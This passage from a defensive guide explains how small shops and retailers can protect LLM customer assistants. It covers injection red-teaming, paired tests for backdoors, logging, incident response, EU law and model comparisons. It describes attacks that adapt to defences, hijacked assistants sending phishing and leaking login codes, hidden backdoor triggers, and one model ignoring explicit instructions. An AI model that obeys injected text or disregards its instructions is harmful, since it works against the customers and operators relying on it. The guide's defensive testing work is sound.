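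A small deployer can use a second model to rewrite the attacks. In PIArena's version, the attacking model makes the text less conspicuous if a defence blocks it, and more forceful if the assistant ignores it. When the assistant had no defence, this raised the average success rate from 56% to 99%. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so testers should set the number of attempts in advance instead of waiting until they run out of attacks. They should use the same number for every version of the assistant.

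The shop can share its results without giving anyone a working attack. It can publish the goals, routes, model version, number of attempts and success rates, and keep the attack texts in a restricted file for retesting. The tests should use invented customers, a payment program that moves no money and a web address the shop owns.

Dziemian and colleagues also withheld most of their attack texts. They published the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed-weight commercial models. A shop that rents one of those commercial models would therefore learn little if its assistant resisted all 95. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so the shop should develop its test attacks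 on the most resistant model it can use.

### Paired tests for backdoors

Injection tests will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary word. To look for one, the shop can extend its comparison of similar brands into a set of paired tests. Each test uses two requests that differ in a single detail, such as the topic, person, language or date, and the shop compares many answers to each. For a date test, the shop should change only the date that its software gives the model.

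Legitimate differences can make the comparison misleading. One brand's kettles may really be worse, and consumer law may differ between countries. The shop can rule out differences in quality by giving the model the same invented specification under both brand names. Whoever judges the answers should see them with the names removed.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. A trigger that works nine times in ten will show up in a few pairs. CrowdStrike found that insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 19% to 27.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 410 answers to each version. At the 5% level, 40 comparisons on a clean model would produce about two false alarms on average, so the shop should repeat any surprising result with new questions.

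No set of pairs can cover every unknown trigger. Thirty brands, ten topics, five languages and twelve months make 18,000 combinations, and collecting ten answers for each would produce 180,000 answers. The list would still leave out every person, misspelling and random phrase that the shop hadn't thought of. Changing one detail at a time also misses a backdoor that needs two triggers together.

### Model versions and updates

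These results apply to one version of the assistant. If the supplier offers a fixed model version, the shop should name it in every request instead of asking for the latest. The shop should also keep version records for the document store and the filters, as it does for the system prompt and tools.

Staying on an old model version can leave an assistant more vulnerable to attack. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% with Opus 5. But an update can also make an assistant less useful. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones.

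Even a change of settings is a reason to retest the assistant. With extended reasoning on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding (7.03%, versus 17.44% with it off) but more often in a browser (31.5% versus 17.8%).

Before an update, the shop should run the old and new versions on the same attacks, normal tasks and paired questions. If the old version had no failures in 300 attempts and the new one has three, the difference could be chance, but somebody should still read each failure because it is an attack that works. The shop can then give the new version to a small share of customers, with the refund tool switched off at first.

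### Logs, alerts and privacy

The shop records the full input to check for hidden instructions, and these records can help explain a bad answer. For that purpose, each record should also include the source and date of every retrieved passage, each tool call and its result, and the final reply.

Few people will read such records closely. Dziemian and colleagues point out that tool logs are often too long and complex for users to inspect, so code should watch for specific events and alert an employee. Useful ones for the shop include:

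- a refund request that the payment program rejects
- one visitor trying several order numbers
- a link to an unfamiliar address
- the same new review appearing before several unusual replies
- a sudden rise in refusals.

The shop should be careful about having a language model summarise the logs, because they contain the attacker's text and could deceive that model too. If the shop does use one, the model should have no tools.

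Full logs also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The shop could restrict access to a few employees, remove card numbers before storing anything, and delete full conversations after 30 days unless an alert has marked them. It can keep version numbers and tool statistics for longer, without names. Removing too much would hide an injection typed into an address field, so the shop should replace personal details with codes and keep the key separately for the same 30 days.

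### After an incident

Suppose an alert shows that the assistant has been giving customers a stranger's returns address. The order of the response matters, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence:

1. **Disable the tools.** Switch off refunds, order lookups and outgoing messages. Since this attack works through answers alone, also replace the chat with a page of contact details.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Stop automatic deletion, and copy the logs, the document store and the current settings.
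3. **Remove the contaminated documents.** Delete the review from the website and its passages from the document store, then search for similar text elsewhere.
4. **Revoke credentials.** Replace every access key that the assistant or the attacker could have reached. If a key has definitely leaked, do this first.
5. **Restore a known version.** Go back to the last model, prompt and document store that passed the tests, and check that the malicious text is not in that copy.
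6. **Inform those affected.** Use the logs to find every customer whose conversation included the review, and tell them what to do, such as calling their bank.

The last step may have to start before the others are finished. If the incident exposed personal data, the shop generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator under the GDPR, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the shop must also tell them without undue delay.

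The preserved input can help the shop find the cause. The shop can run the same conversation on an isolated copy of the assistant, 20 times with the review and 20 times without it. If the false address appears only with the review, the cause is probably an injection. If it appears in both sets of runs, the shop should examine the system prompt and chat template before it suspects the model's weights. Before the assistant goes back into service, the shop should add the attack to its test set, with a harmless address in place of the stranger's.

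## Choosing defences for each kind of deployment

Few deployers have the resources for every check and limit described so far, and some defences are unavailable to some deployers. For example, a shop that uses a website plugin cannot scan the model's weights, while a retailer that runs its own model has no supplier to fix it quickly. The defences to put in place first depend on what the deployer can inspect and who else can supply the assistant with text or training examples.

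The table covers six common settings. The choice of main threat in each row is a judgement, because nobody has reliable figures on how often each attack happens.

| Setting | What the deployer can inspect | Main threat | First three measures | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with the deployer's own software and system prompt | Its prompt, documents, tools and requests, but not the weights or the supplier's filters | Injection through the chat and through outsiders' text | Enforce permissions and spending limits in code; label outside text as tool output; fix the model version and retest before each change | False answers, and changes by the supplier that nobody announces |
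| Website plugin | Its own settings and whatever the dashboard shows | Forged conversation histories and malicious reviews | Choose a plugin that keeps the history on a server; leave reviews out of the document store; connect no tool that moves money or reads orders | Mistakes by the plugin company |
| Shared assistant on a platform | The replies, and the instructions if the author shares them | Hidden instructions from the author | Obtain the instructions or write new ones; compare answers with the plain base model; give it no private data | The author can change it at any time |
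| Model fine-tuned through a provider | The training examples and the replies, but usually not the new weights | Poisoned examples | Read the examples by topic and source; include refusals; run the same tests before and after training | A trigger nobody thought of, or a backdoor in the base model |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Weights, chat template, full input and logs, but seldom the original training data | Injection without a supplier's filters, or a tampered file if the copy comes from a third party | Verify the original developer's files and template; cut the server off from the internet; enforce permissions and limits in code | A backdoor from the original training, and weaknesses that last until staff repair them |
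| Personal or voice assistant with private data | Its own software and connections, but not the emails and invitations that strangers send its users | Indirect injection that steals data or acts in the user's name | Read outside text in a session without tools for sending; allow only known recipients; confirm purchases and messages on a screen | False information, and malicious text stored in memory |

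Some deployments belong in two rows. For example, a shop that puts a fine-tuned model behind a website plugin has to defend against both poisoned examples and forged histories.

Someone using a voice assistant hears only a confident sentence, without the visible warning signs, such as an odd web address, that a customer could notice in a chat window. The microphone may also pick up a television or a visitor. A spoken "yes" is therefore weak proof of consent, and the user's phone should show the exact recipient and amount before the assistant sends a message or buys anything.

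### Renting a model or running one

If the kitchenware shop runs an open-weight model itself, the model changes only when the shop replaces the file, so staff can repeat last month's tests on the same model. They can also run every check that needs the weights, the chat template or the full input, though these checks may still miss a backdoor.

Customers' messages stay on the shop's own computers too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a hosting company can keep the prompts it receives without a backdoor, while a model on an isolated computer cannot send them anywhere. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, suggests that sceptics run a downloaded model with a network monitor open to see that it sends nothing. This is a fair test of the model alone, but a complete assistant could still leak private data through its links and tools.

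With a hosted service, the supplier can train the model against attacks it has seen on many customers, add filters around it and repair a weakness for everyone at once. The shop gets the repair without doing any work, but it cannot see what changed or find out why the assistant suddenly refuses twice as many questions. Pinning the model to one version may not help, because the supplier can change the filters without changing the model.

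As a middle course, the shop can have an outside company run an open-weight model for it. This saves the shop the work of maintaining a server, but the company sees the messages, and the shop has to trust the company about which weights it uses. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server rather than on who made the model. She is right about the privacy of customers' messages, but how a model responds to a malicious review depends largely on its training, wherever it runs.

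### CAISI's comparisons of open-weight and US models

CAISI has published the most useful official comparisons of how models respond to such text, in attacks it calls agent hijacking. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Its parent agency, NIST, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Assistants built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading US models. In the simulations, hijacked assistants sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

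A deployer needs to know how often an attack works, which a ratio doesn't show. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for one attack, in which DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the US models in 4%. Even 4% is too high for the shop, because a single malicious review can reach hundreds of customers.

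More recent results are better for open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released that June, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI ran each model as an office assistant and hid instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It used four malicious tasks and 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on a set of practice scenarios, then measured its success on new ones. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

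CAISI also used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This part of the test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The US models had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their suppliers' extra safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any. CAISI did this to match what customers would get, which is reasonable for a shop choosing between renting a model and hosting one. But we can't tell from the results how much of the difference comes from the models' own training. CAISI also ran the open-weight models on its own servers, and warns that a hosting company's version might behave differently.

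Hartford, who makes uncensored open-weight models, calls the 2025 DeepSeek report "a political hit piece". The politics are hard to miss. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the launch to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a congressman who hoped the report would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. Hartford's technical objections are of mixed quality:

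- **Private tests:** Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private benchmarks. This is a real weakness, although developers could train their models to pass public ones.
- **Missing comparisons:** Hartford complains that CAISI left out other open models. It did omit Llama and Mistral, but gpt-oss is an open-weight model.
- **Local and hosted use:** He accuses the report of blurring the risks of DeepSeek's own app with those of a downloaded copy. The distinction matters for privacy, but CAISI tested downloaded weights, so the hijacking results do apply to a shop that hosts the model.
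- **No evidence of a backdoor:** He is right about this. A model that obeys injected instructions has poor defences, and that is not a sign of sabotage.

Other tests also suggest that deployers should judge each model individually. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists attack success rates from May 2026. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, compared with 34% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 50% for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, and 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, though with only 50 cases Claude's true rate could still be about 6%. In the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more capable models were also not always more resistant.

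A good result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security company Irregular repeatedly caught it reproducing code from memory after explicit instructions not to. This was not a test of injection, but it matters to deployers because they rely on their models to follow explicit instructions. Official evaluations may also leave out hijacking, as CAISI (2026) did when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and published results only on capability and cost.

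Developers' own tests are unlikely to fill the gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and checked 37 families of such models, released between 2025 and April 2026, against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### How much the model's origin matters

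A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) treats a model's Chinese origin as a risk in itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* argues instead that nationality is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, though it also calls for the United States to weaken China's AI developers.

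For injection, the test results support assessing each model individually rather than by its origin. Origin can still matter commercially. The House committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Under such restrictions, a retailer's downloaded copy would keep working, but the retailer might never get a better version.

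A deployer that wants to avoid Chinese models has to trace each model's lineage, because its name may not reveal the base model. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had Chinese base models.

### Who answers for the harm

Whichever model the shop chooses, a customer who is harmed will probably complain to the shop. A British Columbia tribunal heard a complaint of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

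Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a plain error with no attacker involved. If a stranger's review made the shop's assistant give out a false returns address, a court applying the same test would ask whether the shop had taken reasonable care. A shop that had let unchecked reviews into its system prompt would struggle to show that it had. The customer would also need to have relied on the assistant reasonably, as Moffatt did, which would be harder to argue for someone who had talked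 a chatbot into selling a car for $1.

The shop may recover little of its losses from the supplier. Standard contracts for rented models commonly make the customer responsible for how it uses the output and cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. A shop that paid €30 a month under such a cap could recover at most €360. A retailer that hosts its own model may recover nothing, since widely used licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT disclaim nearly all liability. A plugin company may be more willing to negotiate, and the shop could ask it for access to full logs, prompt notice of incidents and a deadline for fixing known flaws.

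The EU's AI Act adds duties that no contract can remove. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system in their work, and a "provider" as anyone who develops one, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The kitchenware shop is probably both. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A line saying so at the top of the chat window removes any doubt.

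Heavier duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment or deciding who gets credit. A retailer's assistant that answers questions about kettles is not high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer let it decide which customers may pay in instalments. The retailer would then need trained people to oversee the system and would have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, so it would need to reconsider its plan to delete conversations after 30 days. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as a machine.

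Fine-tuning seldom makes a shop the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean fine-tuning on about 5 trillion, while a thousand of the shop's conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, come to 1 million.

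### Where OWASP and NIST differ

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, followed by leaks of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, and poisoned data or models. Excessive agency, meaning that an assistant has more tools or freedom than its job requires, is sixth, and misinformation is ninth. OWASP's separate list for assistants that take actions, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, starts with hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges.

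NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks alphabetically, without ranking them. Prompt injection is a small part of one of them, information security. Much of the advice is about management, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, checking outside suppliers, and deciding who can shut a system down and who must report incidents. The profile suggests more than 200 actions, far more than a small business could carry out.

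A manager following NIST would probably start by finding out who is responsible for the assistant. This suits the period before the shop signs a contract, when it can still reject a plugin whose logs it can't inspect. After that, OWASP's lists are more practical, and a developer following them would probably start by attacking the assistant. The order of the lists still needs adjusting for each deployment. Misinformation is ninth on the general list, but for an assistant that can only talk, it is the most likely reason the shop would lose a case like Moffatt's. Excessive agency should rank higher for any assistant with a refund tool, because removing the tool limits the damage from every injection, including new kinds.

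### The decision for a shop without security staff

Suppose the kitchenware shop has five employees, a freelance web developer who comes in once a month, and 3,000 customer conversations a month. It should rent a model from a major supplier and use a plugin that keeps the conversation history on a server.

A hosted model would also be cheaper for the shop than running its own. If each conversation uses 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the shop needs 30 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens a month. That would cost about $29 at the prices for GPT-5.4 mini that CAISI listed in May 2026. Renting a single processor suitable for running its own model, at an assumed $2 an hour, would cost about $1,460 a month regardless of use. The shop would also be slower to deal with security problems, because if researchers published a weakness in its model, nobody would look at it until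 the developer's next visit.

The assistant should do less than the shop first planned. It can answer questions from the shop's own product pages, with reviews left out of the document store. Refunds and order tracking stay on the ordinary account pages, where customers log in, and the assistant only links to them. The shop loses some convenience, but a customer who deceives the assistant can't use it to reach a payment tool or read orders.

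Before launch, the developer should try to alter the conversation history from a browser and post a test review containing a harmless instruction. After that, the developer can realistically run a fixed set of perhaps 30 attacks and 30 normal questions on every visit and after any announced change. The main remaining danger is a wrong answer about a product or a customer's rights. The shop can reduce this danger by showing its written returns policy beside the chat.

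### The decision for a retailer that can host a model

If 2% of a national retailer's 600,000 monthly conversations concern refunds, employees would have to handle 12,000 requests a month without the assistant's help. The retailer therefore has good reason to build refund checks in code, which the small shop can do without, and it has engineers to maintain them.

Renting the same model would cost about $5,850 a month, roughly the rent of four processors. Self-hosting may well cost more once engineers' salaries are included. Privacy, complete logs and control over when the model changes are better reasons to self-host than cost.

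Those advantages justify choosing an open-weight model only if it resists injections well enough. The retailer should test at least two open-weight candidates alongside a hosted model, using its own refund and order tasks, attacks that adapt to each candidate, and the filters it plans to run. Before testing, it should decide what results it will accept. For example, it might reject an open-weight model that follows more than twice as many injected instructions as the hosted one, or any model that wrongly refuses more than 2% of normal requests.

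If a candidate passes, the retailer should take the developer's own signed files, run them on an isolated server and put someone on call at weekends. It could also keep a contract with a hosted supplier as a tested backup in case someone finds a serious fault in its model. If no candidate passes, it should rent a hosted model and keep the refund checks and full logs in its own software.

The same malicious review could reach both the small shop and the retailer. The shop gains little from access to the model's weights because nobody there will examine them, and it can easily do without the tools that make an injection more harmful. The retailer needs those tools and has people to monitor them. If it cut its security team, it would be safer with the small shop's arrangement.
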